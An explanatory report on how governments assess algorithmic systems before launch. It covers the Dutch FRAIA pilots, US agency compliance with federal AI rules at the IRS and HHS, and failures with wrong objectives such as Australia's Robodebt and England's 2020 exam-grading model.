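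Teams usually spread the standard five hours of discussion over two or three days, with three to twenty people in the room. Five hours was plenty for many teams but too short for others. Facilitators from Rijks ICT Gilde, a technology unit within the Dutch government, noted that teams often had time to discuss data quality or an algorithm's performance only in the abstract. A mismatch visible in the definition of the target could still come up in such a discussion, but one that depends on how often investigators record honest mistakes as fraud would not, unless someone had looked at the files beforehand.

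The discussions also depended on who attended. When an outside developer took part, officials left with a better understanding of how their algorithm worked. Some organisations sent only the people needed to answer the questions, and their discussions were limited because nobody was there to challenge the answers. The facilitators had no stake in the project and felt free to ask basic questions about things the team took for granted. An example would be "What exactly does the model predict?" Several organisations doubted that they could run the process without a facilitator, so the FRAIA probably worked better in the pilots than it would without one.

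Some teams had trouble defining a purpose, mainly that of the assessment itself. They had not decided in advance who would receive the completed document or whether it would inform a decision to launch. One participant said the group took a long time to put the purpose into words, but the remaining questions were easier after that. The advice to state the purpose first would apply just as well to the algorithm's goal.

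Several organisations also couldn't tell when they had answered a question adequately, because the FRAIA contains no guidelines on this. The invented benefit office could answer the question about goals with "to prevent fraud" or with three pages on what the law means by fraud, but only the longer answer would make it obvious that recorded errors are not the same as fraud. Johnson and Heidari's students had the same difficulty, and some wanted to know how anyone would review their answers. One who had used the Canadian form, which keeps a running total, understandably wanted to see which alternative choices would give a lower score, although this has nothing to do with whether the system is any good.

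Another participant in the Dutch pilots proposed starting with the part on human rights, so that a team could stop if its algorithm affected none. Straatman and colleagues reject the idea because the parts depend on each other. The new order would save time, but a team that stopped there would never reach the questions about goals and metrics, which are the most likely to expose a wrong target.

### From a concern to a decision

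Straatman and colleagues write that the FRAIA "does not test; it facilitates". If a team concludes from the discussion that an algorithm is unnecessary or does disproportionate harm to people's rights, the organisation has reason to revise or stop it. A favourable discussion does not establish that the organisation should go ahead. This is a fair description of what a discussion can do, but a department under pressure to launch may treat the completed document as permission.

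In some pilots, teams found no effect on fundamental rights but raised ethical problems serious enough to send the case back to the people responsible for it. Straatman and colleagues do not report that any organisation changed or dropped an algorithm as a result. Some may have done so later, but the evaluations took place soon after the final session, the facilitators from Utrecht University did not normally see the completed forms, and the published feedback is anonymous. Straatman and colleagues also point out that the organisations were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm because they had volunteered. A later journal article on the same pilots, *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), advises practitioners on how to get the most out of such assessments.

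A case from San José, California, does include a change. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether object detection could automate the enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (Planetizen, 2024) reports that city employees had been filming streets from a municipal vehicle since December 2023, and that several companies used the footage to train software to recognise "unwanted objects". These included potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

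The city's privacy office had already arranged an impact assessment with Data & Society, a US research institute. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that residents asked what the detection was for, since it might lead to fines, make streets safer or connect people with housing. Many feared that the city would use it to punish people. During the assessment, the Guardian published a front-page article that raised many of the same concerns and caused an outcry. The city then dropped the detection of lived-in vehicles and encampments from its aims and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

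Residents spotted the central problem before wider deployment, and people with authority acted. But Young and Kneese, whose own institute ran the assessment, credit the newspaper article more than the assessment for the city's response. The assessment may have influenced what the city chose to do instead. Nobody can tell from one case whether the city would have changed its plans without the article, or whether the article would have had the same effect if staff had not already heard from residents.

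The residents also objected to more than the software's target. They asked whether the programme was meant to clear encampments or help people into housing. Software that finds tents accurately would serve the first purpose, but whether it would serve the second depends on who receives the list and what they do with it. The residents' question showed that the programme had no clearly stated goal, and without one nobody can say whether the target is wrong.

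They didn't need to know how the software worked to ask this. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* summarises this pilot and two others, one on support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and one with a wellness company. It concludes that people without technical expertise can challenge the premise of a system, and that participants raised risks that technical audits alone would miss. This is plausible for the criminalisation of homelessness, but confirming it would require auditors to examine the same systems independently. Technical audits would probably also find risks that participants miss. A resident who hears that a model "detects fraud" cannot know that its developers trained it on recorded errors unless someone says so. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, advises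 government staff to consult communities before adopting a system in order to uncover false assumptions in its design. Officials who follow that advice should tell residents what the model is trained to predict.

### A study with planted faults

These studies measured changes in opinion, satisfaction, the quality of suggested harms or the completeness of a report. A form could do well on all of these without helping anyone notice that a model predicts the wrong thing. None of the studies gave people a system with a known wrong target and counted how many found it.

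The missing experiment would not be hard to design, and much of it could follow *Farsight* (2024). That study randomly assigned 42 Google employees to different tools for thinking of harms, including an ordinary written guide for comparison. Participants listed harms without help, then with a tool, then without help again for a similar product, to test whether any benefit lasted. Seven researchers rated each harm for likelihood and severity. However, a participant could score well by listing likely and severe harms while missing a fault in the objective.

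To measure detection, researchers would first write files on several imaginary public systems. Each file would contain what an assessor normally receives: the relevant law, a project description, a list of the data, test results and the developers' notes. Each would have a faulty and a sound version, as similar as possible except for what the model predicts. In the benefit office's file, the model would predict recorded errors in the faulty version and proven fraud in the sound one. Both versions would contain a few ordinary problems, such as gaps in the data, so that the target did not stand out. A few experts told about the planted fault would check that a careful reader could find it.

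The researchers would then divide officials at random into three groups with the same files and the same amount of time:

- a control group with no form, asked only to write down any concerns for the person who will approve the launch
- a group with an existing form, such as the Canadian AIA
- a group with the same form and the two extra questions suggested earlier, on the predicted outcome and on high scores that don't matter to the programme

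An assistant would copy everyone's concerns into plain lists so that the layout didn't reveal who had used a form. Raters who didn't know each writer's group or which version of the file they had seen would then score the lists. They would count a detection only if the writer described the specific mismatch and its effect on decisions.

The sound files show how often people raise false alarms. Suppose 30 per cent of the control group find the wrong target in a faulty file, and 5 per cent wrongly report one in a sound file. Among people given a form, the rates are 60 and 50 per cent. Detection has doubled, but mostly because the form has made people suspicious of every target. The gap between faulty and sound files shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10, so the person approving the launch learns much less from an objection by someone with a form.

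Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose a form raises the detection rate from 20 to 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of faulty files that each group must assess is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78.

A study in which each team of four assessed one faulty file would need more than 300 people per group. Johnson and Heidari had at most 12 teams in total, and Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops. Testing individuals would take a quarter as many people, but it would leave out the discussion that the FRAIA depends on. Researchers could also give each team several files, but a team that found a wrong target in the first would look for one in the rest.

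Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than officials with a launch date. They also have no budget or reputation at stake, so the results would not show whether an agency would act on a warning. Researchers already use planted objectives to test people who audit AI models, and those tests have the same limits. A government that requires assessments could get closer to real conditions by adding the two extra questions to a random half of its new forms. It would need independent experts to examine the systems in both halves, because in real projects nobody knows in advance which objectives are wrong.

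## How often assessments are done before launch

Official audits and agencies' inventories of their AI systems give some idea of how often agencies carry out assessments. These sources can show that an assessment exists, but not whether the people who wrote it considered the system's objective. Much of the newest evidence comes from the United States, where agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet OMB's requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it.

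### Five systems at the IRS

In 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS watchdog, audited five high-impact AI systems that the IRS was already using to help select its workload. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three, but under guidance older than M-25-21. Even those three assessments may have come after launch. The IRS began working on AI to classify tax returns in 2017, but federal agencies have had risk-management rules of this kind only since March 2024.

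Four of the five systems had no record of any testing. Staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data and judged them fit for use, so the missing records don't prove that nobody did the work. FedScoop, a trade news site, reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that managers agreed better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made them a priority.

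Written checks would have been especially useful here, because all five systems draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse. On the warehouse's internal web page, the IRS advises users not to rely on warehouse data in place of the source systems for operational decisions, and choosing which cases to work on looks like one. The teams may have had good reasons for using the warehouse anyway, but a later reviewer would need to see those reasons in writing. The research on overclaimed tax credits also showed that the choice of target matters a great deal in this kind of work.

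Five systems are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, which had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025. Even if TIGTA had drawn the five at random, the share of high-impact systems without an assessment could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent. The audit does show that a large agency with decades of experience with statistical models could fail to carry out required assessments of systems that help decide where it directs its staff.

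M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its requirements. In its reply to TIGTA, the IRS instead promised to complete assessments for its "currently deployed" high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline. IRS managers said that as of July they had received no guidance from the Treasury Department on implementing the memorandum, which may explain some of the delay. On 13 July, the IRS introduced standard procedures for evaluating data quality. As of early October, the November date had not arrived, and an assessment completed then will examine targets that the IRS is already using.

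### Systems missing from the list

Auditors can check only the systems they know about. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the IRS's internal inventory of AI uses as of June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022, and reports that 62 entries each had at least one problem with their information.

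More than a quarter of the uses had no statement of how they would benefit the agency. This field is one of the closest in the inventory to a statement of the goal. If it is blank, a reviewer can learn that a model selects tax returns but not what the IRS hopes to achieve by selecting them, and so has no stated goal to compare the model's target with.

Some systems were missing from the inventory altogether. These included several contracted AI tools that the IRS's criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases, and the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me used AI. Other systems were listed late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on software to identify possible insider threats among its own users, but did not list it until June 2025.

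GAO also found a single entry that covered three uses of one model. The IRS had developed the model to help select returns for research audits, and two other business units later used it to select audits based on risk. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the three uses had a similar goal. GAO disagreed because a model can bring different risks and benefits in a new setting. A research programme needs a sample it can use to learn about taxpayers in general, while an enforcement unit wants to find people who owe tax. A target that suits research may therefore not suit enforcement, and an assessment of the original use would not show whether it does.

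The IRS had less capacity to catch such problems in 2025 than in 2024. Its 2024 policy required a central review of AI projects, with more scrutiny for riskier ones, but the IRS suspended those reviews in March 2025 in response to changing federal guidance. The team that oversaw AI also lost more than three-quarters of its staff and stopped checking the quality of inventory entries. It began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. That seems reasonable for such a small team, but nobody could use such an entry to examine a project's objective.

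A February 2026 policy brought back expert review of high-impact systems by a group that includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers. The tax professionals would be well placed to ask whether a model predicts overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax. GAO recommended that the IRS require teams to report how each use supports the agency's strategic goals, and the IRS accepted the recommendation.

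### Why a count is not a compliance rate

The public sees much less of the inventory than auditors do. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's latest public list contained 61 IRS uses, about a quarter of the 225 that TIGTA reported. Agencies can lawfully leave out some research projects and any uses they consider sensitive. An outsider who divides the number of known assessments by the number of listed systems may therefore get a rate that is badly wrong.

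Canada requires departments to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can count and read them. But outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate without a complete list of the systems that the Canadian directive covers, because a department that has published nothing may have no such systems or may have ignored the directive. In the Netherlands, departments may use a similar tool instead of the FRAIA, so a count of completed FRAIAs would understate how many assessments officials do, and a department without one has not necessarily broken any commitment.

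### The April 2026 deadline

As the American deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, compares some of the answers with the inventories that agencies had just updated.

| Agency | What it told reporters | What its updated inventory contained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
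| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Completed compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | No completed independent review for that use, and monitoring still in development |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for two other uses |
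| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still checking its systems | One use reclassified as not high-impact; another, already deployed, did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | No reply | Two uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No update |

These answers describe early April, and some agencies may have finished the work later. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the previous administration's rules had already included many of the same practices.

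NASA and the State Department show why an agency's own statement is weak evidence. NASA said its safeguards were in place, while its inventory listed an unfinished review. Veterans Affairs provided the fullest record, completing nine fields for each of its 90 deployed uses. Those fields show that someone supplied an answer, but a reader would need the assessments themselves to find out whether anyone compared a system's target with its goal.

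Hardly any agencies used the waivers that M-25-21 allows. The Energy Department reported one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department did not classify that tool as high-impact, so it apparently waived a requirement that didn't apply. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. So far, however, an agency could avoid the requirements more simply by deciding that its system was not high-impact.

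### Who gets the high-impact label

Agencies classify their own systems. M-25-21 lists uses presumed to be high-impact, but officials may decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition if they record the decision. In the 2025 inventories, Veterans Affairs classified 59 per cent of its uses as high-impact, Justice 36 per cent and Homeland Security 23 per cent. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found only two high-impact uses among nearly 450 at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and neither was in use yet.

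Agencies do different work, which explains some of this. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA makes few decisions about individual members of the public, and one of its 425 uses is high-impact. HHS's low share is harder to explain, because OMB presumes that many health and safety uses are high-impact, and the department looks after migrant children who arrive without a parent or whom officials have separated from their families. But the low share doesn't prove that HHS misclassified anything, since the department could have hundreds of tools for summarising documents.

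In 2024, HHS listed four uses under the previous administration's equivalents of the "high-impact" label, and none of them was on its high-impact list a year later. One of the four, which HHS had called "safety-impacting", extracts information from border officials' notices about the parents of separated children. In the new inventory, HHS lists the system as presumed high-impact but concludes that it isn't, because it only extracts data and its output is not a principal basis for decisions.

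HHS gave almost the same reason for software that processes reports about the safety of children who have left its care. In 2024 it said a similar tool would also recommend which reports staff should read first. The newer entry doesn't mention that function. The new label may be right if HHS removed it. But if the software still influences the order in which staff read reports, its objective matters, because a model that put the most complete forms first could rank a well-written report about something minor above one about a child in danger.

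A third case was never placed in the presumed category. HHS plans to use generative AI to read essays from applicants for health-care scholarships and make "the first cut at scoring". The scholarships are meant to bring clinicians to places that are short of them, but an AI trained to score essays might reward fluent writing rather than willingness to work in a remote clinic. Nobody knows whether this system has that fault, and under the current label, M-25-21 does not require HHS to carry out an impact assessment that might detect it.

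Some reclassifications look sensible. The two tools that the Energy Department reclassified were general-purpose Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Fully assessing software that helps staff write emails would probably waste time that reviewers could spend on riskier tools. Departments can't examine hundreds of tools closely, so they need some way to choose which ones to assess.

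### Human review and the "principal basis" test

Much depends on what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that most uses of AI in recruitment don't meet this test, including evaluating applicants and reviewing files before a job offer. OPM considered some agencies "overly cautious" and wanted to reassure them, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

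OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision. It does not claim that merely having a human involved is enough. Anex-Ries objects that an AI's summary or recommendation about a candidate can strongly affect who gets the job even if a person makes the final choice. He finds the guidance mostly helpful because it gives agencies clear instructions, but he worries that influential tools will escape basic safeguards.

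Human review can also miss a wrong objective because an official reviews one case at a time, while a wrong target often becomes visible only across many cases. In the invented benefit office, an investigator who opened each flagged application would find an error in 70 per cent of them. She could justify each of those investigations from the file. She would never see the frauds in files the model had not flagged, so she could not tell from her work that the office was pursuing errors instead of fraud. A hiring manager who reads only the applications that software has ranked highest has the same problem.

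The IRS has taken a broader view of its own systems. Money, a personal finance site, quotes an IRS policy that treats AI as high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit. The policy also calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. According to GAO, most of the agency's tax compliance and fraud systems produce a score or recommendation, and an official then decides whether to act on it. If the IRS applied OPM's reasoning, it could argue that many of these systems were not high-impact, and the five that TIGTA examined might never have needed an assessment.

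A dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) concerns the same task that the invented office performs. In January 2026, the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports that SBA's inspector general thinks the pilot is high-impact. Managers told the inspector general that it was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was also missing from SBA's inventory. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses but has since agreed to create one.

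The label may therefore have determined whether anyone would ask what the fraud model predicts. Officials choose the label based on how much a system's output affects people, before anyone has to examine the system's objective. This works well enough when the effect is obvious, but badly when the effect depends on the objective, as with software that sorts a queue. Staff who believe the software merely puts files in a convenient order will see no reason to assess it, but they can't know whether the order is harmless until they know how the software sets it.

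Self-classification also makes compliance rates hard to interpret. Suppose two departments have identical sets of 100 systems. One labels 50 of them high-impact and assesses 40, while the other labels 20 and assesses all 20. The first department's compliance rate is 80 per cent and the second's is 100 per cent, even though the first has assessed twice as many systems. To compare them fairly, an auditor would have to independently classify a random sample of the systems each department left unlabelled.

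### Paperwork and pressure

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst expected organisations to weaken assessments in ways like these. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argues that because the people who build a system know far more about it than any regulator, a rule that requires an assessment must leave them considerable discretion. They will tend to use it in ways that suit their organisation, which in a company means avoiding legal liability and protecting profits. Staff can end up producing the required documents without reconsidering the design.

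Selbst was writing mainly about companies. Government departments have no profits to protect, but they have other incentives. In August 2025 the Treasury's chief information officer told all the department's IT organisations to integrate approved AI tools into their work immediately, after the IRS had already lost most of the team that oversaw AI. OPM also warned that failing to adopt AI may be harming federal hiring. Officials can satisfy such instructions by launching a system, and finding a fault in its target only delays the launch.

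The American record partly fits this account. HHS gave nearly identical explanations for its two child-welfare tools, perhaps because officials had found wording that worked, though the tools do similar things and might deserve similar explanations. NASA's unfinished review suggests that an agency can consider itself compliant before anyone independent has checked its work. The IRS's missing assessments are a different problem, because the agency did not even produce the paperwork.

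In the deadline's defense, agencies did withdraw some systems. Veterans Affairs retired four deployed high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, the State Department retired a pilot, and Labor and NASA said they had stopped or removed uses that did not meet the requirements. If the withdrawn systems could not have complied, the enforceable deadline removed some that voluntary guidance might have left in place. Most of the 90 systems that remained at Veterans Affairs may have been sound, so their number is not a reason to dismiss the four withdrawals.

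But a system can disappear from an inventory for many reasons. In 2025, the IRS's chief technology officer paused or suspended support for 10 of 11 AI projects because staff had left and contracts had lapsed, not because of assessment findings. A department can also move a system back to pre-deployment, where the requirements for deployed systems don't apply, and relaunch it later with the same target. And a system may be withdrawn because it lacked an appeal process or a training plan, which protects the public from that problem but doesn't show whether the system was pursuing the right goal.

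Agencies could clear up much of this by publishing the requirement that each withdrawn system failed to meet. Researchers could also compare how often high-impact and other systems disappeared from the inventories before and after April 2026. If the deadline caused the withdrawals, they should have increased mainly among high-impact systems, whereas budget cuts and lapsed contracts would affect both groups. Researchers would have to track each system under its original label, or they could mistake a reclassified system for one that an agency had switched off.

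Selbst saw some value in imperfect compliance, because the documents could help policymakers learn even if companies didn't improve their designs at first. That has begun to happen. Reporters could challenge HHS's decision about the separated children's records because the department had to publish its reason, and TIGTA could identify the missing IRS assessments because a rule required them. Neither case concerned a system's target, but both gave outsiders a specific system to ask about.

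## Systems that went live with the wrong objective

Inventories and compliance reports rarely show what officials thought about a system's objective before launch. When a system fails badly enough, an inquiry may open the files. Researchers can then ask what objective the system had, what the programme was for, what anyone checked before launch, what the check found, and whether the fault was visible at the time. The table briefly answers these questions for four systems, with much fuller evidence for the first than for the last.

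| | Robodebt, Australia | Exam grades, England, 2020 | MiDAS, Michigan | Integrated Assessment Tool, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it pursued | Gaps between reported income and averaged yearly income | Grades close to each school's past results | Gaps between benefit claims and averaged quarterly wages | A funding level calculated from an assessor's answers |
| What the programme was for | Support in the fortnights when people need it | Grades that let students move on | Support for people out of work | Care that fits each older person's needs |
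| What officials checked | Law, policy, size of debts, response to letters | Accuracy on past results, effects on groups | Unclear | Unclear |
| What the check found | A conflict with the law, and mostly inaccurate debts | Past patterns largely kept | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether the fault was visible | Yes, and officials described it in writing | Yes, in the formula | Yes, in the averaging rule | Possibly, with invented cases |

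### How Robodebt turned honest claims into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, began in 2015 to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages. Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to extracts from its report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the fortnightly rule exists so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing.

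The tax office knew only how much each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often the whole financial year. For years, DHS had compared those totals with the income people reported, and its staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer would contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the total became the main evidence. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed that the total was right, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

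Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefit. Averaging over the year gives her A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. Assume, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to

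500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The system therefore calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Suppose a man has the same wages but claims benefit during the 13 fortnights in which he works, and reports no income. He is entitled to nothing in those fortnights and owes A$6,500. Averaging gives him a debt of A$5,850 too. The calculation produces the same answer for an honest claimant and a dishonest one because it discards the only fact that distinguishes them, when they earned the money. If their employers had given the exact dates of the work, averaging would have been right for both, but employers only had to give the financial year.

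Officials had averaged people's income before Robodebt, which may be why the practice seemed harmless. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they did so rarely, usually with the person's agreement and with other evidence that the person's income was steady. Averaged income is a good proxy for fortnightly income when somebody has confirmed that the income was steady, but Robodebt used averages without that confirmation.

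### What officials knew before Robodebt began

DHS ran its own tests in late 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, quotes an analysis in which averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. The Royal Commission also found that just over 95 per cent of the debts DHS calculated by averaging in 2014 differed from the amount its staff had worked out by hand.

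The fairly small net increase in the first figure can hide much larger errors in individual debts. If two people each owe A$1,000 and averaging gives debts of nothing and A$2,260, the total rises by 13 per cent and both debts are badly wrong. The second figure doesn't show how large the errors were, because it counts a debt that is one dollar out the same as one that is thousands out. Together, the two figures gave DHS good reason to look at individual cases before going further, although a department that wanted larger savings could also have read the 13 per cent increase as good news.

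DHS's lawyers raised concerns about accuracy in July 2014. They suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount, but an official developing the proposal replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official later told the Royal Commission that discussions with the lawyers had ended in agreement that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. This left people to find errors in their debts when they might not know how DHS had calculated them.

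The clearest warning came from the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law. On 7 November 2014, a DSS policy official advised that the proposal was "flawed" because the law required officials to assess employment income by the fortnight. He predicted that some debts would be too high, that people might be put off appealing, and that DSS could not let such a debt reach a tribunal. On 18 December, a DSS lawyer wrote more cautiously that debts calculated by averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015, another DSS official said that averaging conflicted with the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which was to pay people when they were most in need.

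Months before the first pilot, these officials pointed out a legal risk. They also described how the calculation departed from the purpose of the benefit and what would happen to claimants as a result.

The last page of DHS's draft budget proposal, dated December 2014, was a checklist on which somebody had answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether the proposal required legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about the draft or the checklist. In January, DHS did ask its lawyers whether it could require people to respond online and apply a result automatically if they didn't. Nobody asked the lawyers about averaging, so their advice didn't cover it.

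DHS ran a pilot in May and June 2015, after the government had approved the scheme. It contacted 1,000 people and then another 1,600, and about 60 per cent didn't respond, far more than assumed in the budget. The system averaged the income of people who didn't respond, so the pilot showed that DHS would be averaging most people's income. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but according to an email that November, it would not be going to her. The full online version started in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of the pilot. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

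### Why the warning changed nothing

Slow communication is part of the explanation. Two DSS officials who heard about the idea in October 2014 later told investigators they had thought it laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but neither had told DHS. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed on the November advice at the time. The lawyer's advice arrived just before Christmas, and nobody told DHS about it before the holiday.

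DHS can't use that excuse for what happened after 20 January 2015, when DSS sent it written objections. Two DHS officials drafted a reply, and one of them relied on a section of the law that permits averaging only in certain circumstances. Within days, DHS had removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its draft brief's description of the scheme. The version sent to ministers in February still said the law would need to change, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, authorised further work on that basis. By 3 March the proposal said no legislation was needed. The version a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March claimed that DHS would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

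The Royal Commission attributed this to a drive for savings, a minister who had made his expectations plain, officials' feeling that they had to "just get it done", and poor relations between the two departments. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward without testing with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Her director shared her reservations but felt he had no time.

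Acting on the warning would also have been expensive. The proposal was projected to save A$1.1 billion gross, but the government could have obtained those savings lawfully only by retrospectively changing the rules for benefits paid years earlier. The Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed this. An official who insisted on the legal point was therefore arguing against most of the budget measure.

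In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they prepared the 2015 submission. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people, and did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

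Wilson's case also shows that an independent reviewer with the right question can still reach the wrong answer if the agency controls the evidence. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in early 2017 after widespread reports of false debts. DSS first supplied new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the scheme. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating within the law. Averaging continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law.

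The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice about it. It also recommended that agencies make the rules in their automated systems available to independent experts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the changes to the budget process. Attaching the legal advice addresses the stage at which ministers lost sight of the warning. But officials who removed the word "averaging" from a proposal could still claim that advice about averaging no longer applied to it, which is roughly what they told the Ombudsman.

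### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, tested its system much more thoroughly and published the results. In March 2020 the government cancelled most summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual's *Equalities report 2021* (2021) records that students would still receive grades "to support student progression". Schools sent in the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual then standardised the grades with a statistical model because it expected some schools to be more generous than others.

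Ofqual called its model the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. For each subject at each school, the core calculation was

share of students at a grade = C + r × (q − p).

Here, C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The model used results from GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16, to predict the share for this year's class (q) and for the earlier classes (p). The share of this year's students with usable GCSE records is r. The model assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them, before further adjustments to the national results.

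At a school where nobody has recently got an A*, the top grade, in A-level history, the core calculation awards no A* to a class of 20 with the same GCSE results as earlier classes, however good its best student is. If GCSE results predict an A* for 10 per cent of this class and 5 per cent of the earlier ones, and every student has GCSE results on record, the calculation awards one. An outstanding student's grade therefore depended on how well earlier students at the school had done and on classmates' GCSE results.

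*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's report on the model, describes how Ofqual tested the model's accuracy by using it to reproduce an earlier year's results. Schools had never ranked those earlier students for this purpose, so the test had to rank them by their real exam marks. That made the task easier than it would be with teachers' rankings.

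A model can also be accurate for a school but wrong for many of its students. Suppose the model and the exam would both give a class ten As and ten Bs, but four of the students the model gives an A would have got a B in the exam, and four it gives a B would have got an A. The school's totals are right, but eight of the 20 students have the wrong grade. A university that made an offer to one of those eight needs that student's grade to be correct.

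The equality checks looked at groups of students. Ofqual's *Equality impact assessment* (2020), an April review of earlier research, examined how teachers' judgements might be biased. When people later asked whether the model had treated poorer students worse, Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reported that the model had adjusted teachers' grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups, though the adjustments were larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. A further analysis, republished by FE News as *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), concluded that the model's grades would have stayed closer to earlier years' patterns across groups than the teachers' grades did.

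All of this is decent evidence that the model did what Ofqual wanted, but weak evidence that students got the grades they deserved, because these comparisons used previous years' results as the benchmark. A model that perfectly reproduced those results, including any unfairness in them, would have passed.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly four in ten grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Each student instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

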